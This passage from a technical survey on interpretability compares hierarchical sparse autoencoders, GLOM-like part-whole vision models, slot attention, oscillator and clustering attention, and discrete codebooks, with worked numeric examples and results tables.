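In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested a similar design, HiSAE, against known labels. They first trained a model to recognise broad concepts from labelled examples, then used HiSAE to split each concept's embedding into finer ones. On a synthetic dataset about kitchens, HiSAE found ingredients such as apples with an average AUC of 0.80 and varieties such as red apples with 0.79. These averages exclude discovered concepts that did not match any label with a score above 0.7. HiSAE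 started from concepts that people had chosen, which is easier than finding a hierarchy from scratch.

### Finding a parent for each latent

Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, allows more than two levels and lets the links change during training. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each one to a parent in an earlier layer or to a root that is always active. A latent can fire only if its parent does. The loss is much like that of nested dictionaries, since the first layer must reconstruct the embedding alone, then the first two together, and so on.

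A parent and child must fire together, and they must also meet Cao and colleagues' condition that both their directions point towards the child's concept. The layered loss encourages this alignment. Under an ordinary loss, a "tennis" latent could contribute nothing to the direction for rackets if the racket latent supplied all of it. In a Tree SAE, the layer that contains "tennis" has to reconstruct rackets without the racket latent, which is in a later layer.

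With fixed links, a latent that starts under an inactive parent never fires, so it never learns. Tree SAE therefore moves such latents during training to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. For each parent, it adds up the training error on the inputs where that parent fires, then divides the total by one more than its current number of children. The parent with the highest result gets the next child. This is the D'Hondt method, which many parliaments use to allocate seats. If three parents have errors of 60, 40 and 25 and there are four children to place, the first parent gets two and the others get one each.

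In one test with four layers, these moves reduced the share of permanently silent latents in one layer from 8 per cent to almost zero. Cao and colleagues still list the number of silent latents as a weakness of the design.

In a comparison with TopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAE on GPT-2, Tree SAE matched Matryoshka on absorption, and many more of its pairs met both conditions for a parent and child. This is encouraging, but Tree SAE was designed to meet those conditions, so the test favours it. MP-SAE had more absorption than plain TopK, despite its success on artificial data.

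### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

These studies define success differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements and applied them to six designs. They define a child as something more specific within its parent's scope, so a tennis racket can be a child of tennis without being a kind of tennis:

| Requirement | What it demands of "tennis" and "tennis racket" |
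|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can recognise what each latent stands for |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is the more general of the two |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" resembles other children of "tennis", such as "tennis serve" |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" is active too |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as strong as "tennis racket" |
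| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children usually is |
| Conditional correlation | When its children are more strongly active, so is "tennis" |

To score a latent's coherence, the researchers average the similarity between the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. A link passes the abstractness test if the child scores higher than its parent. For example, photographs of tennis rackets should resemble one another more than photographs of tennis in general do. In ImageNet, a large image collection with a human-made hierarchy, 94 per cent of the links passed. To measure sibling similarity, the researchers compare the average embeddings of the images that most strongly activate each child.

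The requirements about activation are easiest to follow with numbers. Here are the activations of two latents on five images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Tennis racket | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

- Activation implication is the probability that the parent is active, given that the child is. "Tennis" is active on all four images that activate "tennis racket", so the score is 1.
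- Activation dominance is the probability that the parent is at least as strong as the child, given that both are active. This holds for images 1 and 2 but not for 3 and 4, so the score is 0.5.
- Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, over the images where at least one child is active. Here "tennis" gets weaker every time "tennis racket" gets stronger, so the score is −1.

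Refinement is 0.8 because four of the five images that activate "tennis" also activate its child. A test that records only whether latents are on or off would show no problem with this pair.

### Building and scoring the graphs

Grandien and colleagues trained the autoencoders on embeddings of images from CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures. The embeddings came from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that processes text and images. CLIP and DINOv2 produced one embedding per image, and Gemma-4 produced 280 patch embeddings per image. Each autoencoder had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active per embedding.

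H-SAE has built-in links. For the other designs, the researchers used Wittenmayer and colleagues' test but raised the threshold from 75 to 90 per cent of the child's total activation. In the table above, "tennis" is active for all 20 units of "tennis racket", so it qualifies as a parent. The researchers then removed small isolated groups and latents with hundreds of children, which were usually noise. They also deleted links that skip a level, so if "sport" leads to "tennis" and "tennis" to "tennis racket", "sport" has no direct link to "tennis racket".

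This procedure admits only pairs with high activation implication, so a parent that has lost a child through ordinary absorption won't be linked to it. For these designs, the size and depth of the graph are more informative than the implication score. The results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Design | Latents in the graph | Latents at depth three or more | Variance left unexplained (%) |
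|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 11.5 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 13.6 |

EWG-SAE applies different sparsity penalties to fixed groups of latents, and was no better than TopK.

Plain TopK did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents appeared in the graph, parents were mostly more general than their children, and siblings were similar. But parents and children often fired with inconsistent strengths, and children seldom fired alongside their parents. Nested dictionaries improved the firing patterns, but the latents in the graph were mostly abstract, and the children were no more reliably specific than expected by chance.

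Nested sparsity gave the only deep hierarchy. With all three encoders, it had more latents at depth three than any other design, reaching 315 with DINOv2 and 588 with Gemma-4. But the clear step from general to specific was between the top two levels, and below that many siblings were close to duplicates. For about 1,700 of the latents trained on CLIP, more than half of the images that activated either the latent or a particular sibling activated both. A reader who follows the tree downwards may therefore find several versions of one concept instead of finer distinctions.

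H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its gate makes parents and children fire together, but the children's coherence scores were close to those of random images. Almost every parent was more coherent than its children, so the abstractness score was near zero, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection with either.

MP-SAE produced no graph on CLIP, although its reconstructions were the best. Grandien and colleagues suggest that choosing latents one at a time prevents similar ones from firing together. For instance, suppose the earlier example also had a latent for the whole image, with the direction (0.89, 0.45). Its dot product with the embedding (2, 1) is 2.24, which is higher than that of "tennis", so MP-SAE would choose it first. It would explain the entire embedding, and "tennis" would not fire. When the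 researchers built a graph with another measure of similarity, only 3 per cent of the links ran from a more general latent to a more specific one.

### Soft absorption

The tennis example has no absorption in the usual sense, because "tennis" always fires when "tennis racket" does. But a strongly active child feature weakens its parent's activation, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. They found it in every design that produced a graph. The average correlation between parents and children was positive, but each design had many groups in which the correlation was negative.

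Partial absorption would produce this pattern. Suppose all five images contain 6 units of the tennis direction, and each unit of the racket latent supplies half a unit of it. The "tennis" latent then has to supply only 5 units when the racket latent fires at 2, and only 2 units when it fires at 8, which exactly matches the table.

The strengths hardly matter for browsing a model's concepts, as long as the links are sensible, but they matter a great deal for editing or monitoring the model. Switching off "tennis" in image 4 would remove only 2 of the 6 units, because the racket latent holds the other 4. An alarm that triggers when "tennis" reaches 3 would miss that image, even though it contains as much tennis as the others.

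Grandien and colleagues think that fixing this may require relaxing the sparsity constraint, since a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations could be more useful. Their results were similar across the three encoders, which suggests that the problem comes more from how the autoencoders are trained than from the embeddings.

The encoder still affects which concepts are grouped together. The group that combined swimming pools with billiards came from the nested-sparsity design, and it also split billiards into two concepts. A sibling-similarity score probably won't catch this mistake, because it uses the same CLIP embeddings that place the two kinds of pool together. Another group put angels with birds, presumably because both have wings, and split chickens into roosters, hens and eggs.

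### Why the designs looked better in their own papers

The two sets of results for nested dictionaries are compatible. Bussmann and colleagues used the first-letter test to check whether a general latent fires on everything it should. Grandien and colleagues also credit Matryoshka with less absorption of this kind. But the test doesn't cover a latent's children, and a "starts with S" latent can fire on everything it should without having any meaningful children.

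The results for nested sparsity differ mainly because the researchers allowed different numbers of active latents. With about 1,050, Zaigrajew and colleagues left 0.7 per cent of the variance in CLIP's embeddings unexplained. With 64, Grandien and colleagues left 11.2 per cent unexplained, about the same as for TopK. At a fixed number of active latents, the design therefore adds a hierarchy without improving accuracy.

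H-SAE's better reconstruction also depends on the size of the TopK autoencoder it is compared with. Muchane and colleagues added specific latents to a dictionary of general ones, so their H-SAE had more latents than the TopK autoencoder. When Grandien and colleagues matched the total size and the number of active latents, H-SAE reconstructed slightly worse than TopK on CLIP and clearly worse on DINOv2.

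Their test of H-SAE's hierarchy may be too harsh, though. They gave H-SAE 361 general latents, while the version that produced many of Muchane and colleagues' examples had about 16,000, and they trained it on far fewer embeddings. They also scored every link in H-SAE, but the procedure for the other designs first discarded latents without a reliable parent. A larger H-SAE might do better, particularly on language, but Muchane and colleagues' selected examples aren't enough to establish that.

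MP-SAE's success on artificial data depended on a tree whose levels were perpendicular. Costa and colleagues compared the directions it learned with the true ones, whereas Grandien and colleagues looked at which latents fire together on real images. Accurate directions and low reconstruction error don't help a reader find a latent's parent if the encoder rarely activates the two together.

Grandien and colleagues did not test Tree SAE. Its gate would give it a perfect score for activation implication, as H-SAE's does, so the informative tests would be whether its children are more specific than their parents and whether parents fire more weakly when their children fire strongly. Cao and colleagues' condition on directions addresses what the links mean, but it does not constrain how strongly a parent fires.

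## What happens when vision models are built to represent parts and wholes?

Sparse autoencoders add a hierarchy to the description of an existing network. Some researchers have instead trained vision networks whose own vectors are meant to group patches into parts and parts into wholes. Since 2022 they have tried reduced versions of GLOM, slots that compete for patches, and new forms of attention. These networks usually form groups of some kind, but few studies have checked the groups against human-labelled parts.

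### Faces and sheep made of ellipses

Culp and colleagues wanted to know whether ambiguous parts could agree on a whole in the way GLOM requires. They gave their two-level model, eGLOM, objects made of five ellipses, arranged as a face, a sheep or one of twenty random shapes. They rotated and moved each object at random and stretched its width and height separately, so a single ellipse gave almost no clue to which part it was. It could be the nose of a narrow face or the mouth of a wide one, and only its position relative to the other ellipses could show which.

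The network received each ellipse as six numbers for its position, size and rotation. The researchers trained it on 500,000 labelled examples. At the last step, it had to predict the type and pose of the whole object from each ellipse's object vector. The training loss also penalised errors in reconstructing the ellipses and included an agreement term like GLOM's.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It had more than twice as many parameters and an easier task, because it always received the ellipses in the same order, such as the nose first. These are the average squared errors:

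| Task | Autoencoder | eGLOM |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each a face or a sheep: error in the ellipses | 0.00061 | 0.0000075 |
| One of twenty random shapes: error in the ellipses | 0.0049 | 0.000012 |
| One of twenty random shapes: error in the object's pose | 0.010 | 0.000026 |

eGLOM's errors were about two orders of magnitude lower. When the researchers distorted one or two ellipses, it moved them back close to where they belonged. When they trained it only on rotations in two opposite quarters of the circle, it still partly recognised objects at the rotations in between, which the autoencoder failed to do.

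With two objects present, eGLOM failed when attention was switched off. It also needed at least five steps to converge, and running it longer could raise the error again. Culp and colleagues suspect that the descriptions of the ellipses drift because the network may revise its own input at every step to correct distortions.

These results are good evidence that averaging similar predictions can sort ten overlapping ellipses into two objects, but weaker evidence for GLOM as a whole. eGLOM was trained with labels to predict the same type and pose from all five ellipses of a face, which is close to training it directly to form an island. Hinton's design has no such labels. The input also contained ready-made parts instead of pixels. The autoencoder was a weak baseline because it had to learn separately about each place in the list of ellipses, whereas a transformer would share its weights across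 them, as eGLOM does. Culp and colleagues list training without labels, using pixels as input and comparing against a transformer as the next steps.

### GLOM on small photographs

In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) introduced Agglomerator, a model that works from pixels. A small convolutional network turns a 32 by 32 pixel image into an 8 by 8 grid of locations. Each location has a column of three levels, which the model updates six times using GLOM's four contributions.

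Their training differs from Hinton's plan. They first used contrastive learning on whole pictures, with class labels to decide which pictures should get different outputs. They then froze the network and trained a classifier on its outputs. Both stages concern the class of the whole picture, and neither rewards patches of the same part for having the same vector, so any islands have to come from how the columns update one another.

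*Agglomerator++* (Sambugaro, Garau and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor on the same five small datasets and again described it as more interpretable than other models. HiLite, another 2024 model, uses similar bottom-up, top-down and consensus updates. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues say it produces hierarchical groupings that people can visualise.

Zeng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement aware and dissimilarity oriented GLOM*, tried to encourage islands more directly. At every update, their model computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors within a level. At the bottom level, pairs above 0 count as similar and should move together, while pairs below 0 should move apart. At the top level the cut-off is −0.2, so more pairs count as similar and the islands should be larger. This step is part of the network's computation, so it adds no terms to the training loss that would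 need balancing.

Both groups reported errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

| Model | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) | Parameters (millions) | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsules with dynamic routing | 10.6 | 82.0 | 6.8 | No |
| Agglomerator | 11.15 | 40.97 | 72 | No |
| Contrastive GLOM | 10.90 | 41.31 | 2 | No |
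| ResNet-110, a convolutional network | 6.41 | 27.76 | 1.7 | Yes |
| ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer | 0.85 | 6.75 | 632 | Yes |

On the three simpler datasets, which show toys, digits and clothes, the two GLOM models did about as well as capsules or better. On CIFAR-100 they roughly halved the capsules' error, so they seem to work better with many classes. The GLOM models are still far behind ordinary networks, although pre-training gives those networks an advantage unrelated to their design.

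The fall from 72 million parameters to 2 million comes from a smaller output stage. Agglomerator passes the top-level vectors of all 64 locations to its classifier. Zeng and colleagues first merge the vectors in each small window, giving more weight to those that differ from their neighbours. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, merging raised the error from 9.1 to 11.6 per cent, and the contrastive step then lowered it to 10.9. With the large output stage, the contrastive step barely changed the error, from 9.1 to 9.0 per cent.

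Training is slow for such small images. Modi and Rawat say a CIFAR-10 classifier of this kind takes almost a day to train. In earlier work, they cut this to a couple of hours by having their network imitate DINOv2, but this requires a large, pretrained vision transformer.

### Are the islands parts?

The claim that Agglomerator is interpretable rests on two kinds of picture. For the first, Garau and colleagues used a five-level version of the model, reduced each location's vector to two numbers and drew it as an arrow. At the lowest level, neighbouring arrows had little in common. In the middle levels they formed several groups, and at the top there were two, one for the object and one for the background. This is the pattern expected from GLOM, but the researchers showed only a few examples and did not compare the groups with labelled parts. On an 8-by-8 grid, a dog's ear may cover only one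 or two locations, so it would be hard to tell whether a group had the right outline.

For the second picture, Garau and colleagues reduced the vectors for whole images to two dimensions. Animals and vehicles overlapped by 2 per cent in their model, compared with 12 per cent in ResNet-110 and 24 per cent in the vision transformer. The labels don't mention animals or vehicles, so the model separated the two groups without being told which classes belonged to each. This is evidence about an is-a hierarchy, in which a car is a vehicle, rather than about how the model represents parts.

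An ablation, which removes one component to test what changes, also raises doubt that studying the islands would show much about how Agglomerator reaches its answers. After a short training run, the model's error on CIFAR-10 was 12.8 per cent with attention and 12.7 per cent without it. Garau and colleagues write that attention is key to the islands. If so, the model classified images just as well without the component that creates them.

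Zeng and colleagues measured agreement between vectors instead of relying on pictures. They scaled every vector at a given level to length 1 and calculated the vectors' variance around their average. Lower variance means more agreement. Under GLOM, variance should fall from the bottom level to the top as small islands merge into larger ones. In Agglomerator, it was higher at the top level than at the bottom. In the contrastive model, it was lower at the top, and both levels had lower variance than Agglomerator's.

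Low variance is a poor sign of islands, however. Take four locations in a row:

| Vectors | Variance | Islands |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 0.25 | Two, with a sharp edge |
| (1, 0), (0.87, 0.5), (0.5, 0.87), (0, 1) | 0.15 | None, only a gradual turn |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | 0 | One, so no parse |

By this measure, a gradual turn beats two perfect islands, and total collapse beats both.

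The published formula for the contrastive step makes this more than a technicality. It subtracts the dissimilar vectors after multiplying them by their similarities, which are negative, and subtracting a negative amount adds it. Take a vector (1, 0) and a dissimilar one, (−0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of −0.6. The formula changes the first to

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48),

whose similarity to the second is 0. The two have moved together. If the code follows the formula, the step pulls dissimilar vectors towards each other, which would lower the variance without making better islands. Zeng and colleagues do show pictures in which objects stand out more clearly from the background with the step than without it, so the formula may simply contain a sign error. Comparing the groups with outlined parts would settle whether the step works.

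### Supplying the tree in advance

A researcher can also avoid searching for a parse by deciding beforehand what the parts are. In *Representing Part-Whole Hierarchies in Foundation Models by Learning Localizability, Composability, and Decomposability*, Hosseinzadeh Taher, Gotway and Liang (2024) did this for medical images with a model called Adam-v2. They divided a region of a chest X-ray into four parts and trained the model with a loss that had three terms. The first fell when a small network could better predict the region's vector from those of its four parts, the second when another network could better predict the parts' vectors from the region's, and the third when the vectors for different crops of the same place agreed more closely. They repeated this at several scales, from the whole image down to small regions.

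Adam-v2 did better than existing medical and self-supervised models across ten tasks, including finding organs and signs of disease from a few labelled examples. Experts also marked ten anatomical landmarks in each of 1,000 X-rays, and Adam-v2's vectors for a given landmark clustered more tightly across patients than those of the other models.

This is useful to a radiologist, but it isn't a parse, because the four parts are pieces of a rectangle and a lung that crosses a dividing line belongs to several of them. Chest X-rays have nearly the same layout in every patient, so a fixed division works much better for them than it would for street scenes. GLOM, by contrast, is supposed to find a different tree for each image.

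Modi and Rawat use labels to define the tree. Their 2026 paper proposes a new version of their GLOM-like network and shows it dividing faces into 11 regions at the lowest level, then 7, 5, 3 and 2. At the second level, for example, the two eyebrows become one region, and at the top only the face and the background are left. Modi and Rawat chose these mergers themselves and trained a separate classifier for each level. The regions therefore have names, which GLOM's islands would lack, but every face gets the same tree. So far they offer only pictures as evidence and leave measurements of the parse to a later paper.

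### Objects first or parts first

Slot Attention, a method from 2020, groups the patches of an image using a fixed number of vectors called slots, rather than a vector at every location for every level. Each slot has a query and each patch has a key, and their dot products give scores, much as in a transformer. But the softmax runs over the slots, so each patch's weights sum to one and the slots compete for it. If a patch has scores of 3, 1 and 0 with three slots, its weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The method then uses these weights to average the patches for each slot, updates the slot with the result, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, each slot ideally represents one object.

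A decoder turns the slots back into patch embeddings. From each slot, it predicts an embedding for every patch and a weight for how strongly the patch belongs to that slot. Each slot's weights form a mask, which a person can lay over the image to see what the slot has grouped. A mask is much like one of GLOM's islands, except that a single slot holds the vector that GLOM would copy to every location in the island.

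Ordinary slots are flat, because nothing marks one as part of another. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compared two ways of adding a second level, both on top of frozen embeddings from DINOv2:

- The top-down model first finds seven objects. It then runs a second round of Slot Attention inside each object's mask to find four parts, so it has 35 slots in all.
- The bottom-up model first finds 32 parts. It then treats their slots as input and groups them into seven objects, so it has 39 slots.

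The researchers trained both models to reconstruct the DINOv2 embeddings separately from each level. They then froze the slots and trained a language model to use them for writing captions and for answering questions from GQA, a benchmark about objects in photographs and how they relate. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Input to the language model | GQA questions answered correctly (%) | Caption score |
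|---|---|---|
| 256 ungrouped patches | 49.28 | 104.06 |
| 7 flat slots | 47.45 | 99.34 |
| 35 flat slots | 48.09 | 99.21 |
| Top-down, all 35 slots | 48.41 | 99.85 |
| Top-down, 28 part slots only | 48.63 | 100.16 |
| Bottom-up, all 39 slots | 47.46 | 97.19 |

The top-down hierarchy beat seven flat slots by about one point on GQA, mostly because it had more slots. Its advantage over 35 flat slots was 0.32 points, less than the variation between training runs. The parts alone did slightly better than the parts and objects together, so the second level added nothing that the language model could use. With DINOv3 embeddings, the top-down model beat seven flat slots by two to three points, but again most of that advantage disappeared when the flat model had 35 slots.

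Ungrouped patches did best on both tasks. This doesn't show that hierarchy itself does harm, because grouping 256 embeddings into 35 slots also discards detail the language model could use. But using this method to get readable slots does make the answers slightly worse.

More readable masks also didn't mean better answers. Increasing the number of flat slots from 7 to 35 improved the answers, but the score for how well the masks separate outlined objects fell from 39.9 to 20.3. The bottom-up model had the highest mask score, 41.3, and the worst captions.

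### Two per cent and 96 per cent

To find out whether the slots matched real parts, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used PACO, a dataset in which people have outlined objects and their parts. They paired each outline with at most one mask, and counted it as located if the area the two shared was at least half of the area they covered together. They then checked whether the model had attached the part to the right object. They also repeated the test with a quarter in place of a half:

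| Measure (%) | Top-down, half | Bottom-up, half | Top-down, quarter | Bottom-up, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects located | 4.69 | 5.82 | 12.48 | 13.34 |
| Parts located | 2.21 | 1.74 | 10.44 | 10.25 |
| Parts located whose assigned object also matched an outline | 0.73 | 0.60 | 5.61 | 5.68 |
| Of those, parts attached to the right object | 96.19 | 97.68 | 91.55 | 91.93 |

The 2 per cent and 96 per cent figures need to be read together. Out of 10,000 outlined parts, the top-down model would locate 221. For 148 of these, the object slot matches no outlined object, so the attachment can't be scored. The model attaches 70 of the remaining 73 correctly, which gives the 96 per cent. That figure therefore describes fewer than one outlined part in a hundred, and a model that found a single part and attached it correctly would score 100 per cent. But the low location figure alone would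 wrongly suggest that the hierarchy links parts to objects badly, when it links them well in the few cases that can be scored.

The high score is also less impressive for the top-down model, because it looks for parts only inside an object it has already found. A part mask that fits an outline is therefore unlikely to belong to the wrong object. The bottom-up model must assign each part to a parent, so its 98 per cent is better evidence, though it covers even fewer parts. The parts a model locates may also be unusually easy ones, such as large parts of isolated objects. The looser test suggests this, since accuracy fell as more parts were counted.

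The test puts both models at a disadvantage because their masks come from a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which is too coarse to follow the handle of a mug. The models also located only about 5 per cent of whole objects, so their difficulty isn't limited to parts. Still, the flat model with 35 slots located 7 per cent of the objects, and adding a hierarchy did not improve on that.

### Why reconstruction doesn't settle the parse

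The models could do their training task well and still find the wrong parts. For example, an image might show a chair with a red back, a red seat and metal legs, next to a metal lamp. To keep the example simple, each embedding is a single number that mostly reflects the material: 1 for the back, 1 for the seat, 5 for the legs and 5 for the lamp. Two slots have to reconstruct all four numbers, and for now each slot can output only one number.

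| Grouping | Outputs | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| By material: back and seat, legs and lamp | 1 and 5 | 0 |
| By object: back, seat and legs, lamp | 2.33 and 5 | 10.7 |

Training would favour the grouping by material, which wrongly puts the chair's legs with the lamp. A stronger decoder, like the ones in these models, can output different values at different positions. A slot for the chair can then produce 1 for the back and 5 for the legs, so both groupings reach an error of 0 and the loss doesn't favour either one.

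Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues make the same point about the level of detail. A chair can be treated as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many small surfaces, and a reconstruction loss doesn't determine which of these is the object and which are the parts. Adding levels makes the ambiguity worse because this choice then arises several times.

Sometimes the alternatives don't even fit into one tree. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a page of text, which can be divided into lines or into sentences. A sentence can begin in the middle of one line and end in the middle of the next, so neither division nests inside the other. A model with two levels would have to choose one, and the right choice depends on whether the goal is to print the page or understand it.

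GLOM would have the same problem, because Hinton also planned to train it mainly by reconstruction. Its regularisers don't specify what the locations should agree about, so patches of a metal surface can agree as easily as patches of a chair.

More information would narrow the choice of grouping. When someone pushes a chair, its legs move with the seat and the lamp stays where it is, so video could favour grouping by object. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest motion, language and interaction as sources of this information, along with losses that specify what each level should keep. Partial labels could also help, but in a hierarchical slot model from 2026 that used them, improving one level could make another worse.

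### Attention that forms clusters

Two recent designs change how locations influence one another, so that clusters form more easily. Neither adds levels of parts and wholes, but a reliable way to form islands at one level would remove one of GLOM's main obstacles.

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replace ordinary units with oscillators. Their model, AKOrN, generalises an equation that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto used to explain how coupled oscillators fall into step. In its simplest form, each oscillator has an angle θ that changes at the rate

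ω_i + K Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i),

where ω_i is its natural speed and K is the strength of the coupling. If one oscillator is at 0 degrees and another at 60, the sine term speeds up the first and slows down the second, so the gap between them shrinks. In AKOrN each oscillator is a vector that turns in several dimensions, and the strength of the coupling is learned. Oscillators that belong to the same object can then come to point the same way.

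The model was competitive with slot-based models at discovering objects. This is evidence that its groups are more readable, because the usual tests of object discovery compare a model's groups with outlines drawn by people. Miyato and colleagues also report better reasoning than with ordinary self-attention and more resistance to noise and deliberate attacks, but a network could improve in these ways without becoming easier to read.

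*Krause Synchronization Transformers* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of how opinions spread in which people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, and each takes the average of all opinions within 0.3 of their own. After one round the opinions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, and they never change again. Softmax attention instead gives every location at least a little weight, so averaging alone would eventually merge GLOM's islands.

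Krause attention applies the same restriction to a transformer, so each token interacts only with nearby tokens whose vectors are similar to its own. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. Liu, Yue and colleagues report better results with much less computation in image classification, image generation and language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. These results suggest that forcing attention to form several clusters need not make a transformer worse, which removes one objection to GLOM.

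The reported gains, however, are higher accuracy and less computation, and neither depends on what the clusters contain. Grouping patches of the same shade of grey saves as much computation as grouping patches that cover a single elephant.

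## What happens when a model is forced to use discrete or sparse codes?

GLOM's islands are nested, and they are also discrete because the vectors at each level take only a few distinct values. Researchers can test discreteness without nesting by making a network choose its vectors from a fixed list, so they don't have to decide how similar two vectors must be to count as the same. Sparsity is a milder constraint that allows only a few units to be active at a time, or only a few connections between units.

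### What rounding loses

Vector quantisation replaces an embedding with the nearest entry, or code, in a learned list called a codebook. Suppose the codebook contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we apply it to the earlier row of 11 vectors, each turned 8 degrees from the one before. Locations 1 to 6 become (1, 0) and locations 7 to 11 become (0, 1), so the row has two islands with a sharp edge between them. Quantisation has reduced the cosine similarity of locations 6 and 7 from 0.99 to 0, and has made locations 1 and 6 identical although they were 40 degrees apart. The edge comes from the codebook, so it isn't evidence that the image has an edge there.

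A network can keep more detail by adding up the *k* nearest codes. Suppose the codebook contains red = (1, 0, 0), round = (0, 1, 0) and shiny = (0, 0, 1):

| Embedding | Nearest code | Sum of the two nearest |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

With one code, the top and bottom embeddings become the same, although one is fairly round and the other fairly shiny. With two codes, those embeddings stay different, but the top and middle ones become the same, because the sum depends only on which codes are present, not on their strengths. A sparse autoencoder would keep the strengths.

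### Codebooks in a language model

In an early test on language models, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserted codebooks into trained transformers and then continued training so that the models could adapt. The codebooks quantise the outputs of attention heads, MLPs or both just before the model adds them to the embedding, so the embedding itself is still a sum of contributions from many layers.

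They began with an artificial language whose hidden structure they knew. A machine with 100 numbered states moves at random from each state to one of ten others, and the model receives only the digits of the state numbers. In the model they studied most closely, every codebook passed on one code out of 10,000, which carries about 13 bits. The 128 numbers of an MLP's output would take 512 bits even at 4 bits each.

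Some codes came to stand for individual states. When a state's code fired, the model was in that state 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neuron. Other codes stood for a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 such combinations, far more than the 128 units. Swapping one state's code for another's in the MLP layers shifted the predictions towards those for the other state, so the model uses the codes.

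However, this model made a valid move only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent without codebooks. Allowing 128 codes at a time restored nearly all of the accuracy, but a reader would then have to interpret 128 codes at each step.

Tamkin and colleagues studied models on ordinary text, with codebooks only on the attention heads and eight codes active at a time. They found codes for football, months and names starting with "B". Codes matched simple text patterns with over 30 per cent higher precision than the best neurons, though the researchers had first selected codes that looked easy to interpret. One code for fighting unexpectedly fired on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it.

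Some codes fired on more than half of the tokens in a passage and seemed to track its topic. The tokens that share such a code are a little like an island, since they all contain exactly the same vector. Without intervention, 7.5 per cent of generated passages mentioned football. Replacing one of the eight codes in each relevant head with a football code raised this to 47.5 per cent, and replacing all eight raised it to 95 per cent. These results are good evidence that the codes affect the output, but the MLPs in these models had no codebooks, so much of the computation never passed through a code.

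### Discrete codes for image patches

Many image generators use vector quantisation. A separate network, the tokeniser, turns each image patch into one code from a list of perhaps 16,000, and a transformer then treats the codes like words. If making codes discrete were enough to make them interpretable, these codes should correspond to recognisable things.

Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens*, tested five tokenisers on images labelled with the wholes, parts and sub-parts they contain. Label purity is how often a code's most common label is the right one. Code purity is how consistently images with the same label get the same codes. They also measured how much of the uncertainty about the label disappears once the code is known. Here are the results for two of the tokenisers:

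| Measure (%) | Wholes | Parts | Sub-parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon: label purity | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Chameleon: code purity | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Chameleon: uncertainty removed | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| LlamaGen: label purity | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| LlamaGen: code purity | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| LlamaGen: uncertainty removed | 13.7 | 4.5 | 13.3 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that codes mostly represent parts, because label purity is highest for parts. But for all five tokenisers, the other two measures are lowest for parts. A very common part label could explain why purity is high while the other measures are low. If 4 per cent of all part labels were "head", guessing "head" for every code would give a purity of 4 per cent without using the codes.

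The low code purity shows that the same part is spread over many codes. But the test exaggerates this spread because the labels apply to whole images. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the codes for the grass also count as codes for "ear".

Other results also suggest that the codes don't behave like words. Nearly all of a tokeniser's codes appeared within the first 100 images. A standard compression method that gives common items shorter encodings shrank captions by 35 per cent but visual codes by only 3 per cent, so there is no small core vocabulary that a person could learn first. The five tokenisers date from 2021 to 2024, and later ones may do better, but making codes discrete does not by itself give them recognisable meanings such as "ear".

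### A few active units

A network can also use sparse codes without rounding their values. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire for any token, and these keep their activation values.

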